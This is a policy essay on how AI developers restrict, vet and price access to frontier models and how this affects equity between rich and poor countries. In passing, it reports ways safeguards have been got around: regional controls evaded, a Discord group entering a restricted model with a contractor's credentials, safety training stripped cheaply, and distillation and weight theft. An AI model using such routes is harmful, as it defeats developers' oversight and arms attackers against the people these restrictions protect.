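# Restricted access and tiered pricing for AI models: what they protect against and what they cost in equity between countries

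## How developers restrict and price access to AI models

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell most of their strongest models as a service. The model runs on servers the company controls, and customers reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Customers never hold a copy of the model, so the company can refuse any of them at any time. Two large American developers now use this control in ways that affect rich and poor countries differently. Anthropic keeps some abilities of its frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) for buyers it has checked. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, charges less for one of its subscriptions in India than in the United States.

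A developer can restrict access to a hosted model by vetting, by location or by price. Vetting means checking a buyer's identity, purpose, security and location before granting access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for security professionals who want fewer restrictions, describes what applicants need. An individual researcher needs a passport or similar photo ID and may also need a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide in two days. A small firm that tests its clients' defences by attacking them typically needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic aims to answer these firms in two weeks but currently takes longer. If a team wants to test power grids or flight systems, Anthropic reviews the application with the US government.

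Location is a blunter test because it excludes firms regardless of their conduct. Anthropic's terms forbid use from certain regions, and its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any firm more than half owned by companies headquartered in those regions, which include China, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic argued that governments there can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also feared distillation, the training of a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

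Price excludes people who cannot afford access, even when developers have not refused them. Developers charge API customers by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and charge most individuals by the month. Price can also add to other barriers. Anthropic does not offer its verification scheme to users of its free plan, so a researcher needs a paid account before vetting can begin.

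None of these controls works on an open-weight model once the developer has published it. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model unobserved. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that whoever gives out information cannot take it back, and that recipients can easily pass it on. A hosting site can remove the file, but copies on other machines remain. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off every customer's access to two new hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a government order, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A developer could not do this to a model that people had already downloaded.

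### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | A little more at each step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
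| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Developers can gate access at any of these levels, admitting only selected users to a website, an API or a download. Solaiman considered gated downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their own circles and nobody can monitor this. A hosted model's weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

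Releasing a model more openly makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Restricting access leaves more power with a few companies, and Solaiman pointed out that the large ones are often concentrated in Western countries, while their systems affect people everywhere.

Shevlane developed a theory of the middle of this range and called it "structured access". The developer lets people use the model through a controlled, arm's-length interaction, without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls. These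 controls are weak on a downloaded model, which is why Shevlane preferred the cloud.

Developers can instead publish some parts of a system and hold back others. Shevlane saw a basic problem with this approach, which is that no amount of "how to" information lets a user do only the beneficial things. Microsoft researchers found this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users needed a substitute for that code to run the chatbot at all, and any who found one had the full chatbot, including its offensive replies.

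An obvious drawback of structured access is that it lets companies with a product to sell control everyone's access. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments already do for shops that sell alcohol. Shevlane also doubted that publishing a model spreads power very far, because each user becomes free to use the model but gets no say over how others use it. Those who are already powerful may gain most, just as handcuffs are sold openly but mainly help the police, who have the legal right to arrest people.

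The handcuffs comparison fits surveillance software well, but it fits a model that finds software flaws less well, because a weak party can use such a model on its own systems without anyone's permission. The appeal to regulation also leaves a gap between countries, because the governments best placed to write the rules are those with frontier developers on their territory, and most countries have no such developers.

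### One model, two releases

The first models that developers restricted were weak by today's standards. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, because it was concerned that people would use the largest to write convincing fake news. With GPT-3 in 2020 it switched to an API that customers had to apply for, and it discouraged them from building open-ended chatbots, though it later launched one itself, ChatGPT. General release then became normal for hosted models. In the spring of 2026, however, Anthropic judged its Mythos model safe for only a handful of organisations. A public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

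That public version, Fable 5, set the current pattern of releasing one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November 2026 pair as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that screen for risky requests about cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted security teams and life scientists through trusted-access programmes, its standing schemes for granting abilities that it withholds from the public. These abilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can help an engineer find and repair a security flaw or help an attacker find and exploit it.

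Mythos and Fable both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetting alone determines who can use which version. For most work, Fable users lose very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on one test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

The safeguards burden people whose legitimate work resembles an attack or a weapons project. Anthropic tuned them cautiously when it launched the first such pair in June, with Mythos 5 going to partners in Project Glasswing, its scheme for defenders of important software. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A hospital's security team may trigger them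 far more often than the average user. Such a team can apply for verification if it can produce the evidence and pay for an account.

### When an available model is still out of reach

Permission to use an AI model does not guarantee that a person can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates a model's availability from a given person's ability to use it, which debates about open and closed models tend to run together. It breaks that ability down into resourcing, technical usability and utility.

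Resourcing covers hardware and money. Open weights do not guarantee a low price. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on their own premises required at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Paying another company to host it cost $16 per million output tokens, slightly more than Anthropic charged for its closed model of the time. Output from DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.10 per million tokens.

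Technical usability is whether people can operate a model, which depends on how simple its interface is, how much skill it takes to set up, and whether the provider accepts users of their age and country. Solaiman and colleagues observed that blocking a region may prevent misuse from there, but may also keep its people from benefiting and leave them behind in technical skill.

Utility is whether a model can do anything worthwhile for a particular user, and language is the clearest example. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 listed eight languages, none of them native to Africa, so a farmer who speaks only Amharic had little use for the model even though Meta gave it away. The list for DeepSeek v3 included dozens of languages, among them Amharic, Swahili and Zulu. Newer models have since replaced both, and a model may still answer poorly in a language it lists.

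The same paper treats high running costs as both a protection and an injustice, since they discourage malicious users but also exclude honest ones. Cost is a crude protection because it sorts people by wealth, so a well-funded criminal group gains access more easily than a university in a poor country.

### Two meanings of "tiered pricing"

People use "tiered pricing" for two different practices, and they often answer arguments about one with arguments about the other. With product tiers, a developer charges different prices for different levels of capability or amounts of use, but each tier has the same price in every country. For example, Gulf News' *OpenAI’s cheaper ChatGPT Go plan goes global after India debut* lists OpenAI's American prices as $8 a month for ChatGPT Go, $20 for Plus and $200 for Pro. With income-based pricing, a developer charges different prices for the same product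 in different countries, based on what buyers there can pay.

ChatGPT's pricing in India combined product tiers with price differences between countries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), the company launched Go in India in August 2025 as a low-cost plan, expanded it to 170 more countries, and in January 2026 began offering it wherever ChatGPT operates. At the Indian launch, the technology site OSTechNix listed Go at ₹399 a month and Plus at ₹1,999. These are product tiers, because the extra money buys a better plan. Go cost between four and five dollars in India and eight in the United States, which is a difference between countries for the same plan. Plus cost slightly more in India than the American price of $20, so Indians got a discount only on the basic plan.

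Outsiders can't easily tell whether ₹399 is income-based pricing in the strict sense. OpenAI may have considered Indian incomes, or it may have wanted to win a huge market before its rivals did. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026), it also gave Indian users a free year of Go from 4 November 2025, which renews at ₹399 a month unless they cancel. The free year looks more like a promotion than an affordability policy.

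Product tiers offer a buyer with little money a weaker or more limited product, while income-based pricing offers that buyer the same product for less. Few people in Lagos can afford a $200 plan, which is an objection to product tiers and, if anything, a reason to want income-based prices. Anthropic's verification scheme also has three "access tiers", but these sort applicants by the security work they may do and are unrelated to price.

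### Three questions about equity

Equity between countries should also be divided into three questions: who can use a model, who gains from its use, and who is harmed by it. The answers can differ even for the same country and model.

Who can use a model depends on permission, price and the practical conditions that Solaiman and colleagues described. A count of approved organisations or paying subscribers in each country is a partial measure of this access.

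Who benefits from a model is a separate question from who uses it. If a vetted company in California uses Mythos to repair a widely used program, a clinic in Malawi that runs the program is safer once it installs the repair. A student who pays for a chatbot that handles their language badly, however, may gain nothing from it.

Finally, a model may harm people who neither used it nor gained from it. A criminal with a powerful hacking model can attack a bank in any country. The bank's own access to such models does not affect whether the criminal chooses it, though it may affect how well the bank resists the attack. Solaiman counted opportunities lost through lack of access as a harm in itself. That loss belongs with the first two questions, because a restriction that causes it may also protect the same country from an attack.

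## The case for limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users

Developers that restrict their strongest models argue that the same ability can help or harm depending on who has it, and that for a while they can control who has it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this dual-use problem as the reason the company blocks most security work on its public models. A security team and an attacker may type the same request, and a filter that sees only the request has to treat them the same way. A developer that has checked its customers can help the security team and refuse the attacker.

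### Cyberattack, biological misuse and theft

Most widely used software contains security flaws that nobody has noticed, because finding them used to take rare skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company had used a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, on a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported all of these to the software's maintainers, who fixed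 them.

An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws. Restricting the model is meant to let defenders search the code first, so that maintainers can repair it before attackers get a comparable model. On this argument, the restriction needs to last only long enough for the repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

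*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, argues that defenders need the head start because they adopt new tools more slowly than attackers. Criminals and hostile states have a direct incentive to try a new model and little to stop them, while many hospitals and utilities lack the money, the expertise or the confidence in AI to do the same. Rapid progress makes this worse. The UK government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight.

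Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict help with biology, because a model that speeds up drug development might also speed up work on a weapon. A head start helps much less in biology than in software, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that fast. The restriction therefore has to keep the capability from dangerous users for much longer, and developers have made it broader. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that its Fable models would keep blocking professional work in biology and drug development, which left most researchers in those fields with the weaker Opus models.

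Some evidence suggests that people attempt this kind of misuse. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reported that Anthropic had described at least five cases in which suspected rogue actors got around the controls that keep Claude out of certain regions. Those cases support checking identities, since blocking by location had failed, but they don't show how much the model would have helped. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that outsiders have little evidence for judging this. Anthropic had given outside reviewers a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, but it had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. Its own finding on that risk rested largely on subjective evidence.

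A rival or a criminal can also defeat a restriction by copying the model. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt list theft of the weights, distillation and unauthorised access as the main routes. Theft of the weights is the worst case because the thief escapes every safeguard. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from a large Llama 2 model for under $200 in computing costs. Distillation requires only an account and many of the model's answers, so limiting access to fewer, better-known customers leaves the developer with fewer accounts to watch.

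Attackers may still gain access to a model limited to vetted users, and the restriction may increase that risk. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt pointed out that a model only a few organisations can use is a high-value target, and its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. Developers therefore vet an applicant's computer security as well as its intentions. A hospital with good intentions but poor security can fail that test, even though it may need the model's help more than most applicants.

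### Differential access

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, turned this reasoning into a general method called "differential access", which means shaping who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The paper was partly a criticism of developers, who often decided whether to withhold a capability based on possible misuse, without considering whether important defenders could use it safely. IAPS warned that this could leave defenders without tools while attackers stole a model, built their own or used an open one just behind the frontier.

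IAPS described three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | Capabilities it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk ones, such as those that open models already match | Everyone, with extra encouragement for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk ones, and some higher-risk ones | Users who pass checks, with more for those the developer trusts most | Hard to administer, and small defenders may miss out |
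| Deny by Default | Those that could give a criminal gang the powers of a state | A few closely monitored defenders | Most defenders go without |

To choose between them, a developer first measures what the model can do. IAPS suggested using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer should rate a model by its highest score on any kind of task, so a model that scores 2 on one kind and 5 on another counts as a 5.

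Next the developer decides what it wants to achieve, which narrows the list of users. If the aim is to remove flaws from free software that thousands of companies rely on, the people who maintain that software are better candidates than a power company's emergency response team. Finally the developer rates each candidate on maturity (how securely and competently the candidate could use the model) and criticality (how much depends on the candidate).

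IAPS would give early access to companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which score high on both criticality and maturity. It would give the same priority to critical organisations that score low on maturity, such as many energy and water companies, but these would also need help with security and adoption. Skilled security researchers would come next, because they can protect many others even if little depends on them directly.

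Some of IAPS's measures of criticality favour multinational firms because they count market share, revenue and users. Malawi's electricity company would do badly on those but better on another measure, whether an organisation keeps an essential service running. Whether a utility in a poor country gets access could therefore depend on how a developer weighs the measures.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started near the Deny by Default end. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing and gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services run much of the world's cloud computing, while Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom make devices or chips. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco sell security and networking products. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than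 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. All eleven launch partners are American, but Anthropic wanted them because much of the world uses their products.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 organisations if split equally. It gave another $4 million in cash to groups that support open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The current model, Mythos 5.2, costs less than a third of that.

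By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many were in industries that the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

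Anthropic selected these organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion makes sense if the aim is to prevent the largest disasters, and it explains why Anthropic chose so many suppliers whose code other organisations use, but it disadvantages organisations that serve one small country. Fewer than twenty countries have 100 million inhabitants, so in most countries even an attack that affected every citizen would fall short of that figure.

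Anthropic did not publish a list of countries. The *Financial Times* named fourteen, citing one person familiar with the matter, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces them from a TechCrunch report, which described them as friendly to the United States:

- **High-income, in the World Bank's classification:** Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.
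- **Lower-middle-income:** India.

The list includes no low-income country and none in Africa or Latin America, but it is incomplete. The expansion also covered the United States and at least one country the newspaper did not name. The *Financial Times* also reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

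A partner's software often runs in countries other than the one where it is based. Anthropic noted that most of the new organisations provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond those where they are based, and it planned to expand the scheme's geographical reach "much further". Its defence of the list therefore rests on shared software protecting users in other countries, rather than on the members being representative.

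### From invitations to applications

In the same June announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools, which was more than it could select by hand. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public anyway, with safeguards that also stopped many legitimate defenders from using it at work, so they needed a way to prove who they were.

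Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program previously covered only the company's weaker models. In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that Mythos-class models would follow. SecurityWeek reported that Project Glasswing meanwhile kept growing alongside US government partners, focusing on critical infrastructure organisations that met strict security requirements. On 6 October, Anthropic opened the expanded verification programme and began moving Glasswing members into the highest of its three tiers, all of which now include Mythos 5.2.

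| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test a system, and building the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | The same for systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

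The evidence Anthropic asks for depends on the tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that its staff log in with more than a password. From 15 December 2026, their login method must also resist phishing, and the organisation may no longer use long-lived API keys (codes that let software connect to a model).

Red Team Access has much stricter requirements. A company that tests its own systems must prove it runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate such as ISO/IEC 27001 or at least 12 months of paying outsiders who find flaws. It must name its team's leader and show certificates, published work or a past test report. It must also run background checks and keep the work on devices it controls. A specialist testing firm can qualify with membership of an established industry body or a recent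 public credit for finding a flaw. Government teams can also apply, and the published rules do not require them to be American.

Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the models to protect its clients needs separate permission, and for now its clients may not prompt the models themselves. Anthropic keeps records of use by default to look for abuse, and it bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees violations of its policies.

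### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began by taking applications for access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February, two months before Project Glasswing. In April the company began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI was responding to similar risks, but it tried to spread the tools widely among defenders and rely on identity checks to keep attackers out.

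By May the programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared them by giving each the same kind of task, which was to write a working attack for a flaw that the makers of React, a popular toolkit for building websites, had already made public. Defenders write such attacks to check that a repair works.

- **Default access:** GPT-5.5 refused, and at most offered safer help such as a tool to check whether a system ran an affected version.
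- **Trusted Access:** The same model, with looser safeguards for verified users, wrote the attack along with a vulnerable practice server to run it on. When the user then asked it to attack a live website, it refused.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber:** This version, which OpenAI offered as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure, went on to build the live attack and tested it on a practice system.

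OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not design it to be much more capable. At this level, vetted users were getting permission to use abilities that the public model already had, so the protection depended on other users being unable to get around the public model's refusals.

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access. Users outside it get the standard safeguards, which still allow ordinary code review and patching. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which relaxes these safeguards for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. They must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and secure their account with a physical security key, a small device that proves the owner is present at login. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant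 could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

OpenAI's Daybreak Red, which is for authorised attacks and research into new flaws, is open only to approved businesses. It includes a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, but businesses need further approval to use the newest one, GPT-6 Cyber. Participants at either level may not resell access or pass it on to customers, and signing a contract does not guarantee admission.

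The two companies' programs have become more similar since April, and in some respects Anthropic's is now more open to individuals than OpenAI's. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can now use Mythos 5.2. On OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets relaxed safeguards only on somewhat older models, because OpenAI reserves them on its flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Red customers. Verifying people in large numbers has let OpenAI admit far more users than Anthropic first did, but most of them do not get relaxed safeguards on the flagship.

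### Programmes for biologists

Anthropic's scheme for biology is newer than its cyber programme. In August 2026, the company was still setting it up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic has since announced that researchers can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Mythos 5.2. Researchers who already have cyber access need separate approval, because the Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place.

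OpenAI built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, to help scientists analyse genetic data, study proteins and plan experiments. It restricted the first release, in April 2026, to enterprises in the United States, and in June it opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's *Request access* sets out what applicants must show. The research must be legitimate and have a clear public benefit, such as better treatments or defences against biological attack. The organisation needs a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person responsible for safety. It must limit access to people with an approved need and remove it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form must also pass a government ID check.

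OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, a related page, also requires that the purpose fit the institution's mission and that applicants prove they have authority to apply on its behalf. These conditions suit a university or drug company with a compliance office, but a small laboratory doing equally valuable work may have no one whose job is to write compliance policies.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access for approved organisations. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data, and runs on the older 5.5 model with stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI provides to a limited set of organisations. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review.

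The academic plan is still limited to US universities. It offers free places to laboratories whose university has no enterprise agreement with OpenAI. A laboratory in Kenya or Brazil can apply only if its institution has a business or enterprise agreement, and it then pays the normal rates. OpenAI has thus removed the nationality rule for organisations that can pay but kept it for the free offer, which would help poorer institutions most.

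### Who should do the vetting

All these programmes leave the final choice largely to the companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. Not all supporters of restriction defend this arrangement. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually be best placed to do such work.

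Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would give the US government a much larger role. Developers cannot see classified intelligence about threats, and their programmes appeared to involve few federal agencies or infrastructure operators. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also thought the programmes focused too much on access. Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and many defenders lacked the staff to use it to improve their security. They wanted the government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well, and to help utilities use them.

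Toh and Jain proposed that national AI safety institutes decide how freely each system should circulate, with an international standards body setting common criteria. If the US government took over selecting users, a Kenyan ministry would still have to apply under another country's rules, as it does now. Kenya could expect a say in the rules only under something like the international arrangement, which does not exist.

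### The equity argument for restriction

Supporters can also argue that restriction is fair to poorer countries. A flaw in a common operating system exposes a clinic in Malawi as much as a bank in New York. The bank has security staff who can install a fix quickly and spot an intruder, while the clinic may have nobody. If a developer released a powerful hacking model to everyone at once, the bank could use it to defend itself. The clinic probably couldn't, so its defences would stay the same while attackers became better equipped. On this view, immediate access helps countries with weak defences least, and they are also harmed most if attackers get the capability first.

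IAPS noted that schools, water utilities and healthcare facilities are attractive targets that often cannot afford even basic security tools. This was one reason it wanted developers to give early access to software suppliers and security companies, whose work protects customers who could not use a frontier model themselves. Anthropic followed similar logic when it chose maintainers of code used by governments and companies around the world for early access.

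The argument holds only if the restriction delays attackers and the repairs reach the clinic. Even then, it gives no reason to turn away a competent defender because of where they work. Many poorer countries have a national team that responds to cyberattacks, and IAPS named such teams among the defenders that developers should give threat-detection tools. Admitting a team from Ghana or Bangladesh would give the capability to people who know which local systems are exposed. IAPS warned that both Manage Access and Deny by Default could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders if developers set the tiers carelessly.

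## The case that restriction concentrates benefits in wealthy countries

Most critics of restricted access accept that some AI abilities are dangerous, but they object that the companies deciding whom to trust keep choosing organisations in rich countries, and that the effects will last. Within three weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan asked in *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) who defines a "legitimate" user and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions who need tools such as GPT-Rosalind. The South African columnist Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, warned that inequality could deepen even if AI solved science's hardest problems, because ownership and access would stay with the wealthy.

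The argument has four steps:

1. Developers choose partners by how many people depend on their systems, which favours large firms, most of them in rich countries.
2. Vetting costs a small applicant nearly as much as a large one, so it burdens small and poor applicants most.
3. Early access gives those who have it a lasting advantage.
4. Countries without access have no say in the rules and get little warning of the risks.

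The developers' published criteria support the claims about selection and vetting costs. The claim about lasting advantage is mostly a prediction. There is good evidence that poorer countries have little say in the rules, but much less evidence of how much this harms them.

### Choosing partners by the size of their systems

AIEONME, a small think tank in Argentina, objected to how Anthropic selected its partners, calling the choice "an act of international allocation without an international mandate" in *Claude Mythos*. In *From Spud to Scarcity* (2026), it reviewed the countries and companies reported to be in Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber programmes by early June and found that India was the only member from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). The British think tank Chatham House, in *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), described a concern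 that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity.

Anthropic's selection rule would favour rich countries even if the company ignored where applicants were based, because firms whose code runs on a billion devices are mostly in those countries. Anthropic's defence is that repairs to shared software protect users elsewhere. This defence is weaker for software that serves only one country, such as a national tax system or a local bank's app, because Microsoft has little reason to search that code for flaws.

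AIEONME said it would instead speak of "conditional inclusion" once a Latin American or other Global South organisation was admitted, and it thought the general release of a Mythos-class model would partly remove the imbalance. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale less than a week later, but with safeguards against the cyber abilities at issue. Anthropic's application scheme, opened in October, addresses more of the complaint, because a defender in Ghana or Peru no longer needs an invitation. Admission figures by country would show whether such defenders are being accepted.

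Some rich countries also feared exclusion. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* reported that the US government refused when Anthropic asked whether it could admit more partners. The *Financial Times* later named Australia among the countries in the June expansion. Wealth and an alliance with the United States seem to have helped, but they did not guarantee early access.

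### The fixed costs of vetting

Some vetting costs are about the same however many people will use the model. Suppose that Anthropic's requirements for Red Team Access cost a firm $30,000 in certificates, background checks and staff time. A firm with 75 users, the maximum, would pay $400 per user, while a firm with three would pay $10,000 per user. If the small firm is in Nairobi, it also earns less from each client than a similar firm in London, though an international certificate may cost it just as much.

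In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht expected direct access to the strongest models to go to companies that could "afford to hire the lawyers and lobbyists to make the good list". Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) similarly argued in *Agentic Inequality* that when each country writes its own rules on matters such as data privacy, multinational firms can absorb the cost of complying with all of them more easily than small competitors can.

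In January 2025, the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* doubted that African governments could easily meet the conditions for a licence, because they were not equipped to enforce safeguards against risks such as chemical and biological weapons. The US government abandoned the rule that May.

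Applicants also have to convince developers that they are serious. Sienka Dounia, an African researcher in AI safety, told the Brookings author that developers' scepticism was one difficulty in requesting access to models. This is one person's experience, from before the present programmes existed. Nobody can judge how common such scepticism is until developers publish how many applicants they refuse and where those applicants are from.

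Supporters of vetting can point out that the easiest route, Anthropic's Defense Access for individuals, is now quite cheap. The stricter requirements apply to people who want help attacking systems, where a careless user could do serious damage. Developers also have a reason to insist on good security. AIEONME reported that a private Discord group got into Mythos Preview on its launch day by using a contractor's credentials and guessing the web address.

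Poorer applicants could share the costs of qualifying if one trusted body qualified for all of them. For example, a national response team could run the model for every hospital and utility in its country. Under Anthropic's current rules, the team would probably need separate permission to do this, as firms that protect clients do.

### Whether an early lead lasts

A delay of a few months between the first users of a model and everyone else matters in the long run only if the first users gain an advantage that others can't catch up with. Sharp and colleagues described how this could happen with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They defined agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise from differences in access to agents and in their quality and number.

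Sharp and colleagues' framework has three dimensions. Availability is whether someone can use even one agent. It depends on price, skill and language as well as permission, much as in Solaiman and colleagues' work on access. Quality covers an agent's intelligence, speed, reliability and disposition, and the outside tools and data it can use. They expected intelligence and tools to matter most for inequality, because an agent without tools can only give advice. Quantity is the number of agents a user can run at once. A company with a thousand agents can try many approaches to a problem in parallel, although the gains shrink quickly if the agents are nearly identical.

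Sharp and colleagues thought that agents differed from earlier technologies because someone who runs many agents is more like an employer with a large workforce than a worker with a better tool, and because agents compete with each other directly. If a coffee cooperative's basic agent negotiates with a multinational buyer's premium one, the cooperative may get a worse price than its own manager would have. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the weaker agent predictably loses. It also argues that agents could greatly reduce the power of online platforms over their users, and it leaves open whether the new inequality would be worse than existing ones.

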